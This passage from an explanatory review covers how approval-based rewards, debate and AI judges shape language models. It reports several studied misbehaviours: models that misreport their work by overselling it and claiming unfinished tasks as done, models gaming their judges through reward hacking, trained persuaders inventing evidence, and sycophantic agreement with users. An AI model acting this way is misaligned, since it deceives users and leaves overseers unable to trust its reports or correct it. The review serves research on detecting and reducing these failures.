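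A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because training depends on how the solver's attempts compare with each other. Suppose a judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and a critic's objections reduce these figures to 30% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but it still accepts them three times as often as wrong ones, so training still favors correct mathematics. This stops working if the critic persuades the judge to reject every solution, because all solutions then get the same reward.

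### Does the critic need training?

If training teaches critics to bluff, developers might prefer to leave the critic untrained. The research group Arcadia Alignment explored this option in 2026, using best-of-N selection as a low-compute substitute for training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every combination. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the solver, the critic or both picked their most successful attempts.

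When the solver picked the solutions the judge liked best, with no critic, its win rate rose but its accuracy fell on programming problems and formal proofs. On visual puzzles, its accuracy rose by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced the loss of accuracy on the first two tasks, but using the most effective of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no detectable difference.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by training models. In their preliminary experiments, a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver.

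The two results may be compatible, because a model trained for a long time can find tricks that work on thousands of problems, including tricks that get past a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such general tricks. Its main analysis also covered only 28 problems, and the effect of a better critic may have been too small to detect. For now, the evidence from real training deserves more weight, though neither experiment establishes how much training a critic needs.

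In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8B Llama 3 model to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories the judge couldn't read. They rewarded the model based on the judge's confidence in its side. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training a consultant, which argues without an opponent, in the same way brought no such improvement.

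The researchers in that experiment first trained the judge on human verdicts to improve its calibration. They did this because an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge had agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. The result shows that two trained advocates can help a judge prepared this way. The researchers assigned each model a side, so the result can't show whether training made a model's own answers more truthful.

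It doesn't show that the advocates became modest either. In a sample debate between two copies of the trained model about why a family in a story is travelling, one debater says the story has "explicitly stated" a missionary purpose, and the other says it has "explicitly stated" a financial one. Neither gives a quotation that states the purpose it claims. One transcript is weak evidence, especially without a version from before training, but it shows that debaters can still overstate the evidence even when they face an opponent and their quotations can be checked.

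### From wrong answers to overclaiming

The mathematics experiments measure how often solvers are right and how often judges are fooled. They don't measure whether a solver's stated confidence matches its accuracy, because the solver submits a final answer without a probability. A solver that is 55% sure of its answer submits it in the same form as one that is 99% sure. If the less certain solver admitted its doubts, it could lose votes, and a critic could quote the admission as evidence of a mistake.

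Greater accuracy doesn't imply better calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models were already badly overconfident in mathematics, and that training them on checkable answers raised their confidence further and worsened this overconfidence. So even the model that reached 77.3% on correct answers may have become more overconfident, and a critic's success in keeping accuracy up doesn't show whether it did.

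Mathematics also leaves little room for honest uncertainty in the finished answer, because a proof is either valid or not, and a critic can point to the line where an invalid one fails. In the growth example, the best available answer is a probability, and a critic could not point to a line showing that 90% should have been 40%. Debate might work less well on such questions, and Kenton and colleagues say that judges may find persuasive but unsound arguments much harder to detect.

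An experiment that rewarded persuasion itself measured overclaiming more directly. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models act as prosecutors in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. Each model received a list of evidence and had three turns to convince a juror, played by another model, that the defendant was guilty. Its reward was essentially the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

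Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. With a sceptical juror who started at 10%, Qwen3-4B raised the probability of conviction by 49 points before training and 86 points after. But the number of claims with no basis in the evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims in two unrelated tasks, selling a house and giving advice on nutrition.

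Prosecutors that trained against a sceptical juror made up evidence in nearly all trials, compared with 73% of trials for those that trained against a neutral one. A juror that demands more evidence without checking it may teach a model to make more claims.

Wei and colleagues showed the models some of these invented claims, along with the evidence, and asked whether each claim was true. Models with more training accepted the claims as true more often. Models also made more mistakes when asked while playing the prosecutor than when they assessed the claim separately. Some of the fabrication therefore seems to come from misjudging the evidence rather than from deliberate deception. Rewarding persuasion can apparently make a model worse at judging claims as well as less honest.

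Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that rewarding models for approval causes overclaiming. It didn't test calibration, since the models stated no probabilities for their claims. The models always had to argue for a conviction, and honest arguments, such as logical appeals, were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The same AI model acted as juror and counted the fabrications, so its blind spots could have affected both the belief shifts and the counts.

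It is harder to establish whether anything similar happens in commercial training. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) gives a researcher's account of working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models oversold their work, played down problems and reported that they had finished when they had left parts out. They tended to skip the harder parts, where failure would have been most visible. AI reviewers often accepted these reports, and projects that involved cheating could look better to a reviewer than honest ones that had achieved more.

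The author suspects that the cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training, but did not compare models trained under different rewards. The author also used the models in an unusual way, on very difficult projects with little supervision, and expected the problem to be much rarer in ordinary programming.

When the author asked a model directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically replied at once that it hadn't. This helps separate overselling from sincere error, because a model that sincerely overrated its work would have answered yes. The model could describe its work accurately but left the failures out of its unprompted report. Training that rewards the impression a report makes would produce this pattern.

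## Do judges reward contrarian claims or conventional ones?

A model can oversell its work without being contrarian, by overstating claims that everyone already expects. In ordinary use, judges mostly seem to reward agreement and familiarity, which pulls models towards conventional claims. The main evidence that judges reward contrarian claims comes from judges who are looking for originality. They overrate some ideas that look new, but researchers haven't shown that training on such ratings makes a model contrarian.

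### Agreeing with the user

Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in many commercial assistants. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), the study also found that both people and the reward models trained on their choices often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer.

A judge who likes being agreed with rewards a model for repeating her opinion. In the growth example, a sycophantic model forecasts whatever the user expects, whether that is 2% growth or a stall. It is contrarian only with contrarian users, so if most users hold views close to the consensus, most of its answers will be close to the consensus too.

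Yang and colleagues measured how much of this comes from training on preferences, using three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The table shows the average results across the three models.

| Test | Base model | After imitating example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
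| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or validates the user | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the average change was about a quarter of a point. One model, OLMo 3, went from agreeing with 82% of opinions to 94%, but during a later stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. All three models learned from preferences without a separate reward model, so long training against one might have a larger effect.

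Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. But base models mostly kept their answer when the user replied only that she didn't think it was right. Every model with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model did.

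*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that some kinds of sycophancy increase after RLHF, possibly because the preference data favour agreeable answers. Researchers disagree about how much preference training increases sycophancy, but none of these results suggests that it makes models more likely to contradict their users.

### A preference for familiar text

Raters also seem to prefer predictable text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score correctness and helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical answer (the one to which a base model gives a higher probability) more helpful.

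Zhang and colleagues describe an answer's reward as its real usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and neither estimate could plausibly be zero by chance. If several answers are equally useful, the best policy under RLHF raises each one's original probability to the power

γ = 1 + α/β

and rescales the results to add up to one. As before, β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model.

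Suppose a base model gives each of five growth forecasts at a rate equal to that forecast's probability of being right, and raters find all five equally useful. With α = 0.6, training changes the model's answers as follows.

| Growth forecast | True chance, and share of the base model's answers | Share after training, β = 0.6 (γ = 2) | Share after training, β = 0.2 (γ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 4% | 0.3% |
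| 1% | 25% | 23% | 13% |
| 2% | 40% | 58% | 82% |
| 3% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 4% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

In the publicity contest that Laster and colleagues described, 10% of forecasters would predict zero growth under the same probabilities. Here, only about 0.3% of answers do, because the judges' preference for familiar claims discourages the unusual predictions that the contest encourages.

The figures are only illustrative, partly because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per token and not from whole answers. Familiar wording can also express an unusual claim. For example, the common phrase "the experts have missed this" could introduce a forecast that no expert would make. The HelpSteer result is therefore good evidence that raters like predictable text, but weaker evidence that they like conventional claims.

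### Less varied answers

If preference training favours the typical, a model's answers should become more alike. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier reports of this, including one by Kirk and colleagues (2024). *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a later study by Liu, in which fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, all of a model's answers meant the same thing on 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. On a factual test, that is an improvement if the shared answer is correct.

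*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that preference training reduces variety, but it found that models fine-tuned on examples can be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

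Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that the 0.8 threshold is easy to reach. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded the threshold two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be.

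Neither study compares models before and after preference training, so neither shows whether approval caused the sameness. Sameness also doesn't show whether a model favors conventional or contrarian answers, since it could give the same contrarian answer every time. It is evidence against the contrarian hypothesis mainly when combined with the HelpSteer result, which suggests that the answer that remains is usually the typical one.

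### Conventional and overconfident at once

This is consistent with the evidence that approval can make models overconfident. In the last column of the growth table, the model forecasts 2% in 82% of its answers, although 2% has only a 40% chance of being right. Someone who asked ten times would hear "2%" about eight times and might conclude that the figure was about 80% likely. Zhang and colleagues used their formula to explain repetitive jokes and stories, not overconfidence, but the sharpening that removes unusual answers also inflates the probability of the usual one.

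A preference for unhedged answers can add to the preference for conventional ones. Raters choose hedged answers slightly less often than plain ones, and a reward model can enlarge that gap considerably. If the consensus forecast is closer to 2% than to 1%, a reward model that had learned both preferences would score "Growth will be 2%" above "Growth will probably be about 1%". If the evidence available to the AI justifies a forecast of 1%, the higher-scoring answer is both too close to the consensus and too confident.

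Yao and colleagues measured a model's firmness by how much more probable its preferred answer was than a wrong alternative. Models with further training were generally firmer than their base models. Yet when a user objected and named another answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Such a model can be very sure of the standard answer and still adopt the user's answer when the user disagrees.

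### When judges look for novelty

The strongest evidence that judges reward contrarian claims comes from research ideas, where judges want something new and can't yet check whether it works. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 natural language processing researchers wrote one idea each, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, so that tone was less likely to favour either side. Then 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from.

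Reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. Overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 researchers came up with theirs on the spot.

An idea's overall score correlated strongly with its scores for novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but hardly at all with its score for feasibility (0.10). Reviewers can reasonably value novelty in research, but they would be making a mistake if an idea's apparent originality led them to expect better results than it could produce.

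Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested those expectations in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews.

| Score out of 10 | AI ideas, before → after | Human ideas, before → after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
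|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. After the ideas were carried out, the human ones scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 ideas those differences could be due to chance. Among the AI ideas, the ones that had excited reviewers most beforehand tended to excite them less afterwards.

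The fall in novelty scores is odd, because carrying out an idea doesn't make it less new. The first reviewers may have missed similar earlier work, or their scores may partly have reflected general enthusiasm.

These studies show a bias in evaluation, not an effect of training. No model learned from the reviewers' scores, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced the ideas. Training a model on the first set of overall scores would have pushed it towards ideas like the AI system's, but the second set gives no reason to favour those ideas.

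It is also unclear whether surprise caused the overrating. The AI ideas differed from the human ones in other ways, such as having more ambitious plans for testing. The researchers replaced human evaluations with automatic ones in six of the AI ideas, although excluding those six didn't change the conclusions. The AI system had also written 4,000 candidate ideas per topic and used a model to rank them, so the top-ranked ideas may have been partly ones that looked better than they were, an effect known as the winner's curse. Checking whether scores fell most for the most novel ideas, regardless of who wrote them, would be a cleaner test.

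### Training models on research taste

By 2026, several groups were training models on judgements of research ideas. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations. The judge they used to train a second model was right on 77% of test pairs. The second model read a paper and wrote a group of follow-up ideas, and they rewarded each idea by the share of the others that the judge ranked below it.

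Three strong language models chose the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When an ordinary language model served as the judge during training instead, the figure was 73%. Nobody carried out the ideas, so these win rates measure how often other models chose them.

Citations are a kind of outcome, but they reflect what other researchers found useful or interesting, and more people are available to cite a paper on a popular subject. In one example, the judge correctly favoured a paper on optimisation algorithms because the topic was broad and enduring. A reward like this could easily steer a model towards fashionable subjects. Tong and colleagues didn't measure how far the ideas departed from what experts expected, so we can't tell from the experiment whether training moved the ideas towards or away from those expectations.

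*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to suit individual researchers' taste. To guard against persuasive wording, a separate model removed promotional language and unsupported certainty from each idea before the reward model scored it. Another model deducted points for faults such as invented research gaps, impractical plans and repackaged existing work.

When they removed those deductions and optimized for the taste score alone, the target judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. But the deductions penalized both unsupported claims and unoriginality, so the result doesn't show whether the ideas produced without them were too bold or too unoriginal. When they removed only the rewriting step, the full system won 45 of 76 comparisons, a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

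In the one before-and-after example Gu and colleagues print, training made the idea less sweeping. The original idea was "dynamic, multi-agent" environments for training AI agents, and the later version was a specific comparison between two kinds of rules.

*Debate as Reward* (2026), which also describes training a model to produce scientific ideas, reports many forms of reward hacking. This confirms that models can exploit judges of novelty, but it doesn't show that they do so by being contrarian.

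Rewarding real results doesn't guarantee original ideas either. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that automatically carried out a model's ideas for improving AI training, and used the results as the reward. The average result improved but the best did not, because the model converged on simple ideas. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), an idea received zero reward if its code failed to run. Suppose a simple idea always runs and reaches 50% accuracy, while an ambitious one reaches 70% but fails to run half the time. The average reward is 0.50 for the simple idea and 0.35 for the ambitious one, so training favours the simple idea even though the ambitious one is more accurate when it runs.

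### How the audience changes the direction

Models judged by approval seem to shift towards whatever their judges value, which varies from judge to judge. A lay user with a firm opinion mostly rewards agreement, whether that opinion is contrarian or conventional.

An expert who already knows the standard answer learns little from hearing it again. She may prefer a surprising claim because it tells her something new, or because she takes it as a sign of ability, as the audience does in some economic models of reputation. But if she can spot a bad argument, she is also harder to impress with a baseless claim.

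AI judges may value surprise less than human experts do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI-written reviews of papers focused too much on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews did. Preferences also differ between individuals. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, a reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted Gemini 3.7 Flash's preferences in 91% of pairs, but one human researcher's in only 46%. A model trained to score well with Haiku might therefore change in ways this researcher would not reward.

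A judge who compares many similar answers may favour the odd one out because it is different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she scores a conventional answer at 6 and an unusual one at 5, then adds to each a bonus of twice the share of answers that are of the other kind. If nearly all the answers are conventional, an unusual one scores almost 7 and wins. As unusual answers become more common, their bonus shrinks, and the two kinds score equally when a quarter of the answers are unusual. This resembles the forecasting contests, where a position is rewarded less as more people take it. The effect requires a judge who compares the whole group at once, which an ordinary reward model does not do.

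Such a judge can also spot ideas that only look original. The system in the 2024 study generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. A reviewer who reads one of them may think it is original, but would recognise it as the model's standard answer after reading hundreds.

Whether judges reward contrarian or conventional claims also depends on the question. If a user asks for a capital city, a surprising answer is usually wrong and often easy to check. But if she asks what economists are overlooking, any answer has to depart from the consensus, because restating the standard view wouldn't address her question.

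### An experiment that would test the hypothesis

None of these studies trains two matched models, one on approval and one on outcomes, and then compares how far their claims depart from a consensus. An experiment could do this with economic figures published too recently for the models to know them, using surveys taken before publication as the consensus.

The researchers would start with identical copies of one model. For each figure, they would give every copy the survey average and a private estimate, which they would make by adding random noise of a known size to the true value. They could then calculate the honest forecast exactly, without having to decide what counts as a language model's private evidence.

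Each prompt would cover several economic figures, such as growth, house sales and unemployment. The model would choose which one to lead with, forecast it, state its confidence and argue for its claim. One copy of the model would be rewarded for a judge's approval, without checking the forecast against the outcome. Another would be rewarded based on the squared error of its forecast and a proper scoring rule for its confidence. Both would train with the same algorithm for the same number of steps. Repeating the approval training with lay judges, experts, and judges told to reward insight would show how much the results depend on the judges and their instructions.

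The main test would be to check, as economists do with forecasters, whether a forecast's distance from the consensus predicts its error. In the growth example, where the honest forecast is 1%, a model that forecasts 0.75% is 1.25 points below the 2% consensus and will be 0.25 points too low on average. Its average error therefore grows by 0.2 points for every point it moves from the consensus. For an honest model, distance from the consensus does not predict the error.

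If the survey average and the private estimate each have an error variance of 1, about 320 unrelated figures would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between the two models' slopes. Fewer might be enough because both models would forecast the same figures.

Leading with a surprising figure would not by itself count as exaggeration. If the evidence on house sales differs most from the consensus, a model can sensibly lead with house sales and still forecast them honestly. The researchers would also have to measure calibration separately, because the slope test doesn't measure stated confidence.

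A slope of zero or below in the approval-trained model would count against the contrarian half of the hypothesis, at least for that kind of judge. A positive slope would also count against it if it were no larger than before training, or no larger than in the model trained on outcomes, because approval would then not be the cause. If the slope were positive only when the judge already held an unusual opinion, sycophancy would be the better explanation.

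To confirm the hypothesis, the two models would have to differ, and the approval-trained model's slope would have to be above zero. A difference alone would not be enough because training on outcomes can favour safe choices, as it did with the automated research ideas, so the approval-trained model might look bold only by comparison.

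## Changing the reward so that overclaiming stops paying

Developers can reduce overconfidence without settling whether approval rewards also make models contrarian. They can reward accurate confidence, correct the judge, or change the rules under which answers compete. The remedies with the best results mostly rely on known answers, so they help least with the questions that led developers to use approval rewards.

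### Paying for accurate confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question, discuss its uncertainty and state a confidence between 0 and 1. It earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between its stated confidence and that 1 or 0. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, a model that states 0.6 earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36. A model that states 1 earns 1 or −1, an average of 0.20. Plain right-or-wrong grading would give both an average of 0.60, so the model would lose nothing by overstating its confidence.

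Without the point for a right answer, the model would do best by giving deliberately wrong answers with a stated confidence of 0. Under the Brier penalty alone, these lose nothing, while an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.6 loses 0.24 on average. With the point, an answer with chance p of being right and a stated confidence of p earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the model still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that similar rewards exist for any bounded proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score doesn't qualify, because its penalty has no upper limit.

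They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also ran the experiment on mathematics and tested every model on tasks it had not been trained on.

| Training task and reward | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
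|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy on the training tasks and roughly halved the calibration error on unfamiliar ones. Prompting was no substitute for the penalty. When the researchers told the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

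The error of 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because most of the improvement came from lowering the model's confidence to the right general level. A model that stated 62% for every HotpotQA answer would have had a Brier score of about 0.24. The trained model scored 0.21, compared with 0.37 under right-or-wrong rewards. It also learned, to some extent, to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, it was more confident in the right one about 69% of the time, while the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards did no better than chance.

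The model was still overconfident on unfamiliar tasks. It sometimes gave incompatible answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 1.

The method also needs a known answer for every training question. If a judge's verdicts replaced the answer key, the model would learn to predict the judge. In Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted 94% of answers from a model that was right about 20% of the time. A Brier penalty based on those verdicts would have taught the model to state about 94% confidence.

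### How heavy the penalty should be

A penalty for miscalibration can be too heavy. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares many combinations of rewards for right and wrong answers. If the Brier penalty counts double, an answer with a 0.4 chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.4 earns 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08 on average, while answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Under this reward, a model does better to answer "Unknown" whenever its chance of being right is below one half.

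The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B was right on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Right or wrong, minus Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Right or wrong, minus twice the Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Right or wrong, plus logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

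The doubled penalty reduced accuracy proportionally more on harder questions, as would happen if the model were giving up on those it was likely to get wrong. The same penalty hardly affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to almost zero on another. A developer who tested only on the first set would have missed this drop.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards under which a model still scores best by being honest, but a small error in one direction is penalized more than the same error in the other. Models trained on these rewards mostly erred in the direction with the smaller penalty, and right-or-wrong grading produced the most overconfidence. A developer could use such a reward to make a medical assistant err on the side of caution. But the reward that most favored caution cut accuracy on the easier problems of one mathematics set from 53% to 33%, although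 in theory it gives a model no reason to answer wrongly.

Tan and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, which Bereket and Leskovec had found to cause overconfidence.

### Correcting the judge

Leng and colleagues had found that reward models favour high stated confidence regardless of the answer. They tried two corrections that need no answer key, one of which was to retrain the reward model. They took pairs of answers in which one was labelled as better, and made a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each answer. They then trained the reward model to prefer the high-confidence copy when the answer was the better of the pair, and the low-confidence copy when it was the worse.

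Their other correction keeps the original reward model but hides the stated confidence from it. A program removes the confidence score, has the reward model rate the bare answer, and compares this rating, r, with a running average of recent ratings, m. If the model's stated confidence is s, on a scale from 0 to 1, its reward is

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

Suppose the running average is 1.0. An answer rated 1.5 gets a reward of 2.0 if the model claimed certainty and 1.0 if it claimed no confidence. An answer rated 0.5 gets 0 with certainty and 1.0 with no confidence.

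On common-sense questions, Llama3-8B had a calibration error of 0.22 when trained against the uncorrected reward model with confidence scores included. Retraining the reward model reduced the error to 0.12, and hiding the confidence scores reduced it to 0.05, with almost no change in accuracy. On school mathematics without written reasoning, the error was still at least 0.80 with either correction.

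Both corrections tie confidence to what raters liked, which may not be what was true. If raters preferred a persuasive wrong answer, the retrained reward model would reward stating it confidently. The formula is also not a proper scoring rule. Its reward changes linearly with confidence, so a model earns the most by claiming certainty whenever its expected rating is above average and no confidence whenever it is below. The formula may have helped because the model had expressed near certainty about everything, so almost any pressure to lower its confidence was an improvement.

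The reward can also reflect a judge's uncertainty. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a 26-billion-parameter judge built by their company, FuturixAI, to estimate the probability that a solution's final answer is correct. They adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 answers from other models, each known to be right or wrong, and used the result as the reward. A solution then gets about half a point if the judge is undecided about it.

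They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with several different rewards.

| Reward | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge of the same size | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge did as well as the answer key, though its lead over the ordinary judge could be due to chance. Over 100 training steps, the calibrated judge's average probability stayed 4 to 6 points below the model's true accuracy, so the model showed no sign of learning to fool it.

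The judge was less reliable on difficult material. In a separate run on problems that the model mostly failed, the judge gave the answers an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. On programming problems, 74% of the answers to which it gave an unadjusted probability above 90% were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest readjusting the judge with about a hundred labelled examples of the harder kind.

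These results come from one run per reward, and the judge was about fifteen times the size of the model it trained. They don't show what would happen with a judge weaker than the model, which is where Kenton and colleagues saw reward hacking.

Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated only the judge, and the model never stated a confidence. A developer could combine their approach with the reward that Damani and colleagues used by replacing the answer key with the judge's probability. The model would then earn the most reward by stating the probability it expected the judge to give. That would be an honest estimate if the judge were well calibrated, but on the hard problems above, the model would learn to state about 28% when it should state 17%.

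### Replacing the prize with a lottery

In the house-price contest, reporting 1 instead of an honest 0.6 raised a forecaster's chance of beating nine honest rivals from 10% to 60%. The lottery that Witkowski and colleagues designed removes this temptation. Each forecaster gets a score of 1 minus her Brier penalty. With n forecasters, her chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others).

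If all ten report 0.6, each has a 10% chance. If one of them reports 1, her chance rises to 11.6% if prices fall but drops to 3.6% if they don't, for an average of 8.4%. Nothing she reports affects the other nine scores, so whatever the others report, she can improve her chances only by raising her own expected score. The Brier rule makes that score highest when she reports honestly.

However, the lottery often rewards the wrong person. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. A perfect forecaster among ten would win at most 20% of the time, even if the other nine were as wrong as possible.

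To reduce the role of luck, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of events grows. The researchers also prove that no rule can achieve this for every kind of event. If a hundred events always turn out the same way, their outcomes reveal no more about skill than one outcome would. Economic forecasts have some of this problem, since one recession can make forecasts of growth, employment and house prices all wrong.

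Ordinary RLHF has no prize for standing out, so a lottery would change little. A lottery is more relevant when a developer keeps only the best of several models or answers. It has to be based on actual outcomes, because one based on a judge's scores would still favour whatever the judge likes.

### Debates about probabilities

Debate can work without an answer key, but a dishonest debater can hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose he claims that a huge number is prime and divides the claim into ten parts, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. His opponent can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime. But finding a factor may be beyond any computer, so she knows that one of the ten parts is false but can't say which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

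*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the error. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges a subclaim simple enough to check.

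In the last round, the prover chooses whether the estimate is too high or too low. It gains the difference between the estimate and the human verdict if it is right, and loses the difference if it is wrong. Suppose a subclaim has a 0.6 chance of being true and the estimator gives it 0.9. If the prover chooses "too high", it gains 0.9 when the subclaim is false and loses 0.1 when it is true, an average gain of 0.30. If the estimator had given 0.6, the prover's average gain would be zero either way. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, so it has a reason to avoid both overconfidence and underconfidence. Earlier rounds work similarly for smaller stakes, with the estimator's next set of probabilities in place of the human verdict.

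In the prime number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten parts is false and give each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which part is false either, so it can't show that any of these estimates is far off. But if one part is false, the whole claim is false, and the prover's argument fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if its argument doesn't depend too heavily on any small part of the evidence. They also prove that an estimator can match a dishonest prover, on average, without much more computing power than its opponent, although the amount it needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem.

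The protocol is deliberately cautious. If two thirds of published studies find that a drug works, a few flawed studies won't change the majority. If only 50 out of 99 do, a single flawed study would reverse the majority, so the prover tends to lose even if all 50 are sound. This discourages firm conclusions from fragile evidence, but it also rejects some correct arguments.

### A failed attempt to train it

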